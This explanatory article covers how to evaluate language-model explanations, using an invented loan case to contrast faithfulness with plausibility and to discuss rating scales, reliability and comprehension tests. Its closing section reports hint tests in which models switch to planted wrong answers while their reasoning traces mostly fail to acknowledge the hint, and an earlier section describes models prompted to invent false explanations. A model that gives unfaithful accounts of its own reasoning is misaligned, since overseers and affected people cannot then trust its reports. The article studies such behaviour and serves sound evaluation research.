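# Evaluating explanations from language models with user ratings and objective measures together

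## The kinds of explanation and the kinds of measure

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece using probabilities it computes from the text so far. Organisations use these models to support decisions in lending, medicine and law, and the models can explain their answers in fluent prose. A model computes each answer using billions of numerical parameters, which nobody can understand simply by reading them. An explanation is readable, but it may or may not accurately describe the computation.

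Researchers evaluate these explanations in two broad ways. They ask people whether an explanation seems transparent, easy to follow or fair. They also run tests that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as checking whether the explanation names the factors that influenced the model's answer. The two kinds of results can disagree, and researchers can easily report one as if it were the other.

In an invented example, a lender uses a language model to screen loan applications. An applicant asks for 9,000 euros, earns 3,200 euros a month and pays 960 euros a month on existing debts. The file also contains a postcode, an employment history and bank statements. The model's answer is "refuse". A loan officer sees that answer and can overrule it, and the applicant gets a letter.

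### What a user may receive

The officer or the applicant could get any of six things by way of explanation.

| Explanation | In the loan case | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace (or chain of thought) | A page of working that ends in "refuse" | The application, before any answer exists |
| Summary of the trace | Three sentences in place of that page | The trace |
| Post-hoc self-explanation | The model's reply when the officer asks why | The application and the finished answer |
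| Explanation from another model | A letter from a separate letter-writing model | The application and the finished answer |
| Prose account of feature-importance scores | A sentence naming the part of the file that weighed most | Measured effects of each part of the file on the answer |
| Cited sources | Links to the lender's credit policy and a bank statement | Documents that a search fetched before the answer, or matched to it afterwards |

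"Post-hoc" means the explanation comes after the answer is final. A self-explanation is any explanation a model gives of its own answer, so the term covers both the trace and the later reply.

Some of these could report how the model reached its answer. Others can only argue that the answer is a good one. The order of events matters a great deal here, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it out as probabilities. Let x be the application, ŷ the answer, r a reasoning trace and z a post-hoc explanation. A model that reasons before it answers generates

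r ~ p(r | x), then ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, r)

and a model that answers before it explains generates

ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x), then z ~ p(z | x, ŷ).

The answer depends on r, so the words of a trace can be among its causes. The answer does not depend on z, so a post-hoc explanation can at best describe a process that has already finished. A trace is therefore a more plausible report of how the model reached its answer, but Sun warns that even a coherent trace may rationalise an answer that other factors determined. A summary of the trace has the same weakness, and it may also omit the sentence that mattered most.

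The post-hoc self-explanation is a harder case. The same model reads the same file, so whatever influenced the answer might also shape the explanation and make it accurate, but nothing guarantees this. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model has no access to the internal processes that generated its output, which makes real introspection unlikely. A separate letter-writing model is in an even worse position to explain the answer, because it sees the file and the verdict and composes reasons that would fit, which only justifies the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make this point in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* about text generators that learn from human-written explanations, which produce convincing text with no guarantee that it matches the process behind the answer.

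Feature-importance scores estimate how much each part of the input affects the model's output. One way to compute them is to delete, mask or replace one part of the input, record how much the output changes, and repeat this for every part, which gives a list of scores (a₁, …, aₙ), one for each part. Other methods compute similar scores from gradients or from a simpler model that approximates the original. Because the scores come from the model's behaviour, they could be evidence of how it produced the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that when a language model turns the scores into sentences, it can over-interpret them, omit some, or invent causal claims that they do not support.

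Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, repeat a list from earlier work that includes retrieved sources alongside feature attribution, prose explanation and chain of thought. If a search fetched the credit policy before the model answered, the policy was part of the input and may well have affected the answer. But the link shows only that a passage supports the refusal, not whether the model used it, so a citation on its own counts as justification.

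Justifications can be useful. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh. If a letter gives the applicant's debts as the reason for a decision, an officer can weigh that argument by checking the debts in the file. An applicant who pays off a debt because of the letter is relying on it as a report of what led to the decision.

### What people say and what tests show

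Four qualities depend on what users say. Perceived transparency is how far they feel an explanation shows how the model reached its answer. Perceived understandability is how easy they find the explanation to follow. Perceived fairness is how fair they find the decision, the process behind it and the explanation they got. Atakishiyev and colleagues define trust as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions.

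"Transparency" can also be defined without reference to what users perceive. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the level to which a system provides information about its internal workings and its training data. A lender could become more transparent in that sense by publishing technical documentation that left applicants feeling no better informed, while a friendly letter could make them feel better informed without providing any of that information.

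The objective measures include faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the model's answer. Researchers can only estimate faithfulness through indirect tests. Many of these tests use a counterfactual, a changed version of the input such as the same loan file with a different postcode, to check whether the answer changes too.

Simulatability is how well a reader can predict the model's answers on other inputs from its explanation. The officer reads the model's explanation for refusing one applicant, gets ten new files, and guesses what the model will do with each. The score is how often the guesses match the model's answers, whether or not those answers are right.

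Answer accuracy is whether the answers are right, and measuring it requires an outside standard, such as the lender's written policy or the applicant's later repayments. Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. If the model gets 80 files right out of 100, a loan officer with perfect reliance accepts those 80 and overrules the other 20. An officer who accepts all 100 catches none of the errors. Sensitivity is how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and response bias is how readily they accept any answer. The second officer has no sensitivity and an extreme response bias.

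Simulatability and reliance both involve people, but they are objective measures because they are scored by comparing what people do with a fact about the model or the case. Reliability applies to both user ratings and objective measures. It is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when it is repeated or when a different rater applies it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The most damaging confusion is between faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply the distinction to language models and call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. They also argue that these models produce plausible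 explanations almost by default. Developers train the models on human-written text and then reward replies that human raters find coherent. Neither step rewards an accurate account of the model's computation.

Plausibility also varies with the reader. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats it as dependent on the user's knowledge and biases. A credit specialist may spot an error in a debt calculation that the applicant finds convincing.

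Suppose that, in the invented loan case, the model refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode. It would have approved the loan if the postcode were different and the finances the same, but would still have refused if the debts were halved. Four different letters could go out about this refusal.

| | Clear | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "The postcode on your form led to this refusal. With another postcode and the same finances, you would have got the loan." | "Field ADDR_PC carried the dominant negative attribution; all other spans fell below threshold." |
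| Unfaithful | "Repayments on your debts take 30% of your income, which leaves too little room for a new loan." | "Insufficient amortisation headroom against encumbered disposable income precluded a favourable determination." |

A survey of applicants would easily show which letters are clear, but not which are faithful, because applicants can't change the postcode and run the model again to check.

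The clear, unfaithful letter is well written. Its figure is right (960 is 30% of 3,200), lenders do care about debt, and it could even be a sound argument for refusing the loan. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns against confusing a correct argument for solving the task with a description of how the model solved it. The clear, faithful letter is easy to follow, but most people will think it gives a terrible reason to refuse a loan. An explanation can therefore also be clear without being plausible, and a questionnaire that combines the two will produce ratings that are hard to interpret. None of the four letters shows whether the refusal was correct, because the applicant might have defaulted whatever the model's reason was.

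Raw model weights are the extreme case of a faithful explanation. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) points out that revealing all of a neural network's mathematical operations and parameters always gives a perfectly complete explanation of it. The paper's example is ResNet, an image classifier that is tiny by today's standards but has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture. A letter giving the applicant the equivalent for the loan model would be completely faithful, since it would leave out nothing of the process, but it would also be useless. A computer could use the weights to reproduce the model's behaviour on any application, but the loan officer could not predict a single answer from them.

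An explanation written in ordinary words can still be impossible for people to understand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one component turns a model's internal activity into text and another rebuilds the activity from that text. The text could work perfectly for the second component even if every word in it had a new meaning that no human knew.

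### Why neither side can stand in for the other

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to compare against. Human-written reasons for a refusal show how a human would have decided.

The postcode letter suggests that user ratings can be misleading, not merely noisy. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the general point that when a model works in an implausible way, a faithful explanation of it is also implausible, so measures of plausibility mark it down unfairly. Users would then give a low rating to the one letter that plainly exposes the fault. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that people who ask for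 an explanation want to understand how the decision came about, not to be persuaded that it is correct, even when it is.

Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they accept correct answers more often and perform better. The highlights are useful but, by design, reveal nothing about how the model decides. A lender that measured only its officers' reliance could not distinguish this system from one with faithful explanations.

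Faithfulness scores also don't measure whether an explanation helps its reader. The letter about field ADDR_PC would score well, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong answer, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, so a high score is little evidence that the model's judgement is sound.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes and must leave something out, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input where it doesn't match the process. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and over which range of inputs. The lender's letters might be faithful for refusals based on income but quite unfaithful for applicants with little credit history.

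### Which decisions need which measure

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on how the explanation will be used. For a student who asks for the value of 5!, the best explanation is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, regardless of how the model computed the answer. They group finance with medicine and law as fields where explanations must be faithful. That seems right for lending as a whole, but several people depend on the same loan refusal, and they need different things from its explanation.

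A designer choosing between two layouts of the same letter can rely on ratings of understandability, because the content is the same. Shortening or softening the text changes the content, so someone has to check its faithfulness again. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limits. They recommend that systems offer more detailed explanations, even if this makes them harder to read, and that evaluators consider the whole range from simple to detailed.

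An auditor needs faithfulness and answer accuracy, and can tolerate poorly presented output. Applicants' ratings are almost irrelevant to finding out whether postcodes drive refusals. Appropriate reliance is the main measure for the loan officer, who decides when to overrule the model.

Refused applicants need the most from an explanation. Tomsett and colleagues note that applicants may want to know how to change their behaviour to get a lower risk score, and that people subject to a decision may want to challenge it. Both require an account that is true and that the applicant can follow. American rules emphasise truth. *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires a lender's reasons to describe accurately the factors it actually considered, even if the applicant may not see how a factor, such as "age of automobile", relates to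 creditworthiness. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with giving these reasons when complex algorithms make the decision, but the bureau withdrew it in May 2025. From 1 January, Colorado banks must also show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*), but a list of data does not show which item mattered.

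European law requires explanations of automated credit decisions to be understandable to the people affected. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), concerns a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Merely communicating an algorithm is not enough, and according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, neither is a detailed step-by-step description. These limits rule out raw weights and probably a raw reasoning trace. Separate duties under the EU's AI Act will apply to creditworthiness systems from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After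 The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The clear, faithful letter does this by mentioning another postcode. An applicant can understand that sentence, and anyone with access to the model can check it.

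## Asking users how transparent and understandable an explanation is

The lender in the running example wants to know how its refusal letters come across. It could ask applicants a single question, such as "Was this letter clear?" This would be easy, but the answers would be hard to interpret. One applicant might mean that the sentences were easy to read, another that they now know how the model decides, and a third that the letter was polite. A better questionnaire takes more work, because researchers have to decide what they want to measure, find or adapt a scale, word the items, try them on a few people, and check that the answers are consistent.

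### Deciding what the questions are about

Questionnaires often fail to distinguish between understanding the explanation, understanding the model, and feeling that one understands. People understand the explanation if they can correctly repeat and apply its content, and they understand the model if they know what drives its answers. Self-ratings measure only the feeling of understanding. For example, a model might refuse someone a loan because of their postcode, while the letter explaining the decision says that debt repayments take 30% of their income. The applicant may understand the letter perfectly and feel well informed, yet be wrong about why the model refused the loan.

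In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians explanations from a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They asked separately whether the clinicians understood the explanation and whether it helped them understand the model better. On a scale from −2 to +2, average agreement was 0.74 for the first question and 0.60 for the second. Both figures are self-reports, which the study did not check with a test. Clinicians who already trusted such models more also reported understanding the explanations better, by 0.34 points for each extra point of trust. That result was barely significant, but it suggests that ratings of understanding may partly measure attitudes to the technology.

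Perceived transparency is harder to define, because researchers use "transparency", "explainability" and "understandability" partly as synonyms. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026), in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, note that users who don't understand what a technology is doing may still not feel that it lacks transparency. Their scales, developed in studies of 191, 23 and 73 people, measure how much transparency users perceive and, separately, how much they need. The distinction would help the lender, since a loan officer may want far more detail than an applicant. Hein and colleagues state that a high score does not show that a technology is transparent, and that researchers need knowledge questions to find out whether it is.

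Fairness needs a scale of its own, because an applicant can follow a letter easily and still find the decision outrageous.

### The main scales

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), later published in a journal as *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). They define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system, so the scale is designed to measure a feeling. Users rate eight statements on a five-point Likert scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The first statement is "From the explanation, I understand how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." Other statements cover whether the explanation is satisfying, has sufficient detail, seems complete, is useful to the user's goals, and lets the user judge when to trust the system.

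The evidence for its validity is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 practitioners whether each candidate item was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They counted "useful" together with "essential", which makes it easier for an item to pass. Even so, average agreement was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates, which is below the minimum of 0.50 that the paper cites.

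They then had eight students and junior researchers rate good and deliberately poor explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the poor ones 30.00, a large gap that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The first average is odd, since eight items scored from 1 to 5 cannot add up to more than 40. The poor explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors, so the test shows little about how users would rate a fluent, sensible but false explanation on this scale. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add that the scale was not designed for untrained users, such as most loan applicants.

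Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) introduced the System Causability Scale in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, adapting parts of a well-known usability questionnaire. Its ten items include "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality" and "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations". *APOLLO* (2024), a paper on a tool that warns people about phishing emails, defines the score as the sum of the ten answers, each from 1 to 5, divided by 50. It gives the range as 0 to 1, but the lowest possible score is 10/50, or 0.2. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as average, or 3.4 per item, which is a little above neutral.

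The total score combines very different qualities. One item covers whether the explanations arrived "in a timely and efficient manner", so a confusing explanation could gain points for being prompt. The scoring rule also doesn't reverse any items, so someone who ticks "strongly agree" for every item without reading them gives a perfect score.

Research on recommender systems, which suggest films, products or hotels, has gone further in splitting transparency into parts. Earlier studies often used a single questionnaire item, "I understood why the items were recommended to me". To measure transparency more broadly, Hellmann, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2022), in *Development of an Instrument for Measuring Users' Perception of Transparency*, interviewed six people about services like Netflix, collected 92 possible items from the interviews and the literature, and cut them to 34. Then 171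 people answered these items after using Amazon, Spotify, Netflix, Tripadvisor or Booking. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose answers rise and fall together, left 13 items in four groups.

| Group | Item from the scale | Possible loan version |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "I understood what data was used by the system to infer my preferences." | I understand which data about me the model used. |
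| Output | "I understood why the items were recommended to me." | I understand why the model refused my application. |
| Functionality | "The system provided information about how my preferences were inferred." | The letter gave information about how the model assessed my data. |
| Interaction | "I know what needs to be changed in order to get better recommendations." | I know what I would have to change to get the loan. |

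The groups would help the lender see which part of a letter needs work. But Hellmann and colleagues used the same 171 people to find the groups and to confirm them, which is weak confirmation, and they call the scale a first iteration. The items also don't detect false beliefs. For example, an applicant with the debt letter could strongly agree with the last statement, pay off half the debt and get refused again.

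Silva and colleagues derived a questionnaire for untrained users from a study of 286 people. It has three factors, which they call transparency, usability and simulatability. Simulatability is also the name of an objective measure based on scored predictions, but here it consists of users' ratings. The researchers leave the questionnaire's reliability and validity across studies to future work.

### Wording the items and trying them out

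Most of these scales need rewriting before a loan applicant can answer them. Each item should make one claim about one named thing. "The explanation was clear and complete" makes two claims but allows only one answer. "I understand this letter" and "From this letter, I understand how the model decided" are better as separate items, because an applicant may agree with only one of them.

People should also be able to know the answer to the question they are asked. Loan applicants can judge whether a lender's letter has enough detail for them, but not whether it is complete, because they can't see what the lender left out.

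Items where agreement counts against the explanation help catch people who agree with everything, but they can be confusing. The first version of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale had one, about irrelevant details, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it after many practitioners found it confusing. A plain statement such as "Parts of this letter confused me" might work better than one containing "not".

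A translated questionnaire needs further checks. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) prepared an Italian version of the System Causability Scale in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*. They translated the items into Italian and back into English, calculated how relevant the items were, and held cognitive interviews, in which typical users explained what they thought the items meant. Such interviews are just as useful for items in their original language. A few might show, for example, that applicants take "how the model decided" to mean how long the bank took.

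A pilot tests the whole procedure. In several pilots with 54 people in total, Silva and colleagues found that the study took longer than expected and that some people answered carelessly. They raised the pay, added a screening quiz, changed some of the explanations and introduced them better. By contrast, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea with a new questionnaire in English, without a pilot or expert review. Its three items on understanding an AI system were still highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha of 0.904), but Rehman states that they do not measure demonstrated comprehension.

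### Checking reliability with Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha estimates how consistently a set of items measures whatever they have in common:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σsᵢ²/s_T²)

Here k is the number of items, sᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i (a measure of how far they spread), and s_T² is the variance of people's total scores. If people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others, the totals spread out much more than the separate items do, and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0.

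Suppose five applicants rate a letter on three items from 1 to 5.

| Applicant | Easy to follow | Clear wording | I understand this letter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Variance | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 15 |

The item variances add up to 5.7, so

α = 3/2 × (1 − 5.7/15) = 1.5 × 0.62 = 0.93.

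A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.7, so this value looks excellent, although five people are far too few for a real estimate. But all five could have been rating the clear, unfaithful letter. A high alpha shows that the items correlate, not that they measure the right thing. Three paraphrases of the same question will produce a high alpha whatever the question is.

Alpha also rises with the number of items. If the k items have similar variances, alpha is roughly kr̄/(1 + (k − 1)r̄), where r̄ is the average correlation between items. With r̄ = 0.43, eight items give an alpha of 0.86 and three give 0.69. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation of 0.71 for their eight-item scale, but the formula gives about 0.95 for that correlation. Unless the item variances differ greatly, one of the two reported figures is probably wrong.

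Researchers who use several scales also need to check that the scales measure different things. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) compares average ratings across 30 scenarios and finds that satisfaction, trust, completeness, understandability and most other qualities are closely correlated. Good explanations may tend to be good in every way, or people may form one general impression and base each rating on it.

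Alpha is calculated from answers given in a single sitting, so it doesn't measure whether the same people would answer the same way later. To check this, the lender could send some applicants the same letter and questions again after two weeks and correlate the two sets of scores.

### Adding a short comprehension test

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) show in *Beyond Satisfaction* why ratings should be paired with a test. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. In a practice round, one group got no explanations. Another got useful ones, such as advice to file later because a person with a long lifespan benefits from higher monthly payments. A third got empty ones, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." Everyone then took a test without explanations.

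People who read the useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for people who read the empty ones. If the explanations made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large (the p-value) would be 0.0025. A satisfaction survey alone would have missed this difference, because the two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

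The benefit of the useful explanations was less clear in comparison with no explanation. Participants who saw no explanation were wrong by 2.87 years, which was not significantly different from the error of those who saw useful explanations (p = 0.073), though those who saw useful explanations did earn significantly larger bonuses. Some ratings were also more informative than others. Satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with test error (r = −0.07), while ratings of how much the explanations had helped had a moderate negative correlation with it (r = −0.32). However, participants saw their errors during the test and gave their ratings afterwards, so they may have inferred from good scores that the explanations had helped.

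That suggests collecting ratings before the test. The order also matters because a test can change how people rate their own understanding. In earlier work cited by Shymanski and colleagues, these ratings fell after a test, an example of the illusion of explanatory depth.

For the lender, a minimal version would start with two self-ratings, "I understand this letter" and "From this letter, I understand how the model decided". It would then ask four questions while the debt letter is still visible, so that they test comprehension rather than memory.

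| Question | What it tests | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| According to the letter, what led to the refusal? | Understanding the letter | Debt repayments |
| Another person earns 2,000 euros a month and repays 600. Is that a larger, smaller or equal share of income? | Understanding the letter | Equal (30%) |
| With half the debts and everything else the same, would the model approve this loan? | Understanding the model | No |
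| With another postcode and everything else the same, would the model approve this loan? | Understanding the model | Yes |

The correct answers to the first two questions come from the letter, and those to the last two come from changing the application and running the model again. A careful reader of the debt letter would probably get the first two right and the last two wrong, but still give high self-ratings. A combined score would hide this pattern, so the lender should report a separate score for each pair.

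A few precautions make the results easier to trust. A question about postcodes may make people suspect that postcodes matter, so the lender should also ask about other changes, including some that have no effect. It should also give the questions to people who have not seen the letter, because common sense or guessing may answer some of them. Two questions of each kind are enough to compare groups of applicants, but far too few to assess any one person.

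### How the response format changes the result

The form of a question can change how users rate the same explanation. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* uses a complexity scale that runs from −2 for too simple to +2 for too complex, with 0 as the ideal. An ordinary agreement item such as "The explanation was simple" would not distinguish a pleasantly simple explanation from one that is too simple to be useful. However, an average of 0 on the two-sided scale could mean that every user found the complexity ideal, or that half found the explanation too simple and half found it too complex, so researchers should report the whole distribution.

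The timing of the question can also affect ratings. When Brown and colleagues asked clinicians to rate each explanation immediately after seeing it, explanations that scored the importance of each feature were rated significantly higher on understanding than the two alternatives. When they asked for one overall rating of each type at the end, the differences were no longer significant, although there were also fewer ratings to analyse.

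The biggest difference may be between judging explanations one at a time and comparing them. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, had 99 people do both. The participants imagined that they were news reporters with assistants who suggested headlines. Each read a snippet of an article and then saw 11 responses, one at a time and in random order. Most came from GPT-3.5. Some gave the explanation before the headline and some after it. Others used reasoning from a related topic, or only claimed that the model had thought deeply. Several also drew on the writer's earlier headlines. Two contained deliberately false explanations, for which the researchers told the model to invent an account that differed from its actual logic. The paper lists 11 explanation styles, but according to its appendix, the journalist's original headline replaced one of them.

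Participants rated every response from 1 to 5 on three statements: "This response makes sense", "This response actively helps me decide on a final headline" and "I trust this assistant". They then ranked three sets of responses by trustworthiness and repeated everything with a second article, for a total of 66 ratings per participant.

The separate ratings did not differ significantly between the responses for making sense (p = 0.86), usefulness (p = 0.92) or trust (p = 0.60). The average rating was close to 4, and people trusted the false explanations about as much as the rest.

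The rankings were very different. Among responses that did not use the writer's earlier headlines, people ranked the genuine explanations above the false one, and the false one above the bare claim of deep thought. These differences were all significant (p ≤ 6.3 × 10⁻⁸). Only the order of explanation and headline made no significant difference (p = 0.53). Among responses that did use earlier headlines, people preferred explanations that came after the headline and ranked the false one last. They also ranked explanations that drew on earlier headlines above those that didn't.

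Rankings and ratings both have drawbacks. A ranking forces people to separate responses they may find almost equal. It also shows the order but not the size of the differences, so people might still trust the response they ranked last. With a rating, everyone can tick "somewhat agree" without much thought. The study found no clear difference in trust (p = 0.60), but this doesn't prove that trust was equal. The trust item also asked about the assistant rather than the explanation, which may have made a difference harder to detect.

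Sharma and colleagues argue that ratings are closer to real life than rankings, because people usually see one response at a time. Loan applicants, for example, receive one letter and have nothing to compare it with. A lender that wants to know whether applicants would notice a bad letter should use separate ratings. A designer choosing between two drafts would learn more from a ranking. A study can include both, as long as the ratings come first.

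The rankings can't establish that people can spot an unfaithful explanation when they have others to compare it with, because the researchers assumed that the genuine explanations were faithful. They acknowledge this assumption and did not test what had led the model to its headlines. They compared a model told to explain itself with a model told to make something up, and the first may also have made something up. The false explanations could have looked worse for other reasons too. Those that referred to earlier headlines used randomly chosen, unrelated ones, so readers may have noticed that they were irrelevant, a visible flaw that the debt letter doesn't have.

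### What users' opinions alone can miss

Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, ran a larger study that collected only users' opinions, as ratings and optional written comments. They built a film recommender that predicts a user's rating of each film from five typical kinds of viewer. If a user is 60% one kind and 40% another, and those two would give a film 5 and 3 stars, the prediction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 stars. A language model then wrote short explanations of the recommendations. One version used the viewer types and their weights, another used films the user had rated highly, and a third used both. Only the first reflects how the recommender works, because the recommender does not choose films by comparing them directly with the user's favourites.

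The 326 participants, all students or staff at a Belgian university, each received three recommendations. One group got no explanations. Each of the other three got one version and rated it on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Number of items | What users rated |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Whether they understood why the system recommended the film, and broadly how the system works |
| Effectiveness | 2 | Whether the explanation helped them judge if they would like the film |
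| Persuasion | 1 | Whether it made them more likely to watch the film |
| Trust | 1 | Whether it made them trust the system more |
| Satisfaction | 1 | Whether they were satisfied with the explanation overall |

Users liked all three versions, with a median of 4 out of 5 on every item. The differences were small, but the explanations based on favourite films, which were less faithful, scored significantly higher on both transparency items than those based on the actual model (p = 0.037 and 0.044). Manderlier and colleagues suggest that people found the favourite-film explanations more relatable because they mentioned familiar films.

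Even the explanations based on the model revealed little about it, because the prompt told the language model not to mention the mathematical method or the weights of the viewer types. One explanation recommends *Jurassic Park* for its epic action, its reflections on human ambition and its stunning visuals. Users still tended to agree that such texts helped them understand, in broad terms, how the system works.

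The design has two strengths. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, because the researchers worried that asking people to compare several would imply that some must be better. The transparency items also separate the single recommendation from the system as a whole. But three of the five dimensions have only one item, too few to calculate an alpha. "Effectiveness" is the users' impression that they could make an informed choice, and the study did not check whether they later enjoyed the films. It also did not test how faithfully the language model had turned the viewer types into prose.

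Above all, the ratings can't show what users came to believe. People who gave the favourite-film explanations high marks for transparency may have wrongly concluded that the system looks for films similar to the ones they like. One extra question asking users how the system picks films would have helped to check this.

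## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Nobody has a correct account of why the model refused an application, so the lender's letters can't be checked against one. Asking the model again just produces another explanation. Researchers therefore change part of the input and see whether the decision changes. If the model refuses an application but reliably approves the same application with another postcode, the postcode influenced the refusal, and a letter that omits it is unfaithful in that respect. A letter that names the postcode passes this test, but it may still omit some other influence that nobody thought to test.

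*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two properties that such experiments can measure. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision, and causal faithfulness means that the answer depends on the written reasoning. A letter written after the refusal can have only explanatory faithfulness, while a reasoning trace can have either kind without the other.

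*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early causal test. The researchers cut a trace off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer no longer changes after the third sentence, the remaining sentences probably did not affect it. The paper warns that a trace can pass this test and still be unfaithful. The loan model might need every sentence about debts to reach "refuse", but have started writing about debts because of the postcode.

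### Planted hints

Hint tests measure the explanatory kind. The researcher adds a cue that points to a particular answer, so at least one influence on the model is known in advance. In the loan case, the cue could be a note in the file that a senior colleague would refuse this applicant. *CRoS* (2026) uses a careful version of the procedure:

1. Ask the model questions without a hint and keep those it answers correctly.
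2. Ask them again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, read each trace and decide whether it acknowledges the hint's influence.

The score is the share of switches in which the trace acknowledges the hint. If the note changes 40 of 200 loan decisions and 10 of those 40 traces acknowledge it, the score is 25%, and the other 160 files don't count. Wrong hints make it easier to attribute the switch to the hint, since the model gave the right answer without it. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions, because a model with only four options will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance.

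In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, published results from a test of this kind that used six types of hint on multiple-choice exam questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old. Young ran the same types of hint on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Rates also varied a lot by type of hint, with models acknowledging only 35.5% of the hints that appeared to be their own earlier answer.

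The post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, on research at the AI safety group Redwood Research, finds that all 30 models it covers still follow wrong hints, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, though newer Claude models do so less than older ones. It disputes Anthropic's reports on several later models, which stated that the models hardly used such hints any more, leaving too few switches to score. The GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mention them. However, the developers of most of the newer closed models release only summaries of their traces, and a summary may have left out an acknowledgement that was in the trace. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the post puts the chance that all the basic conclusions are right at around 85%.

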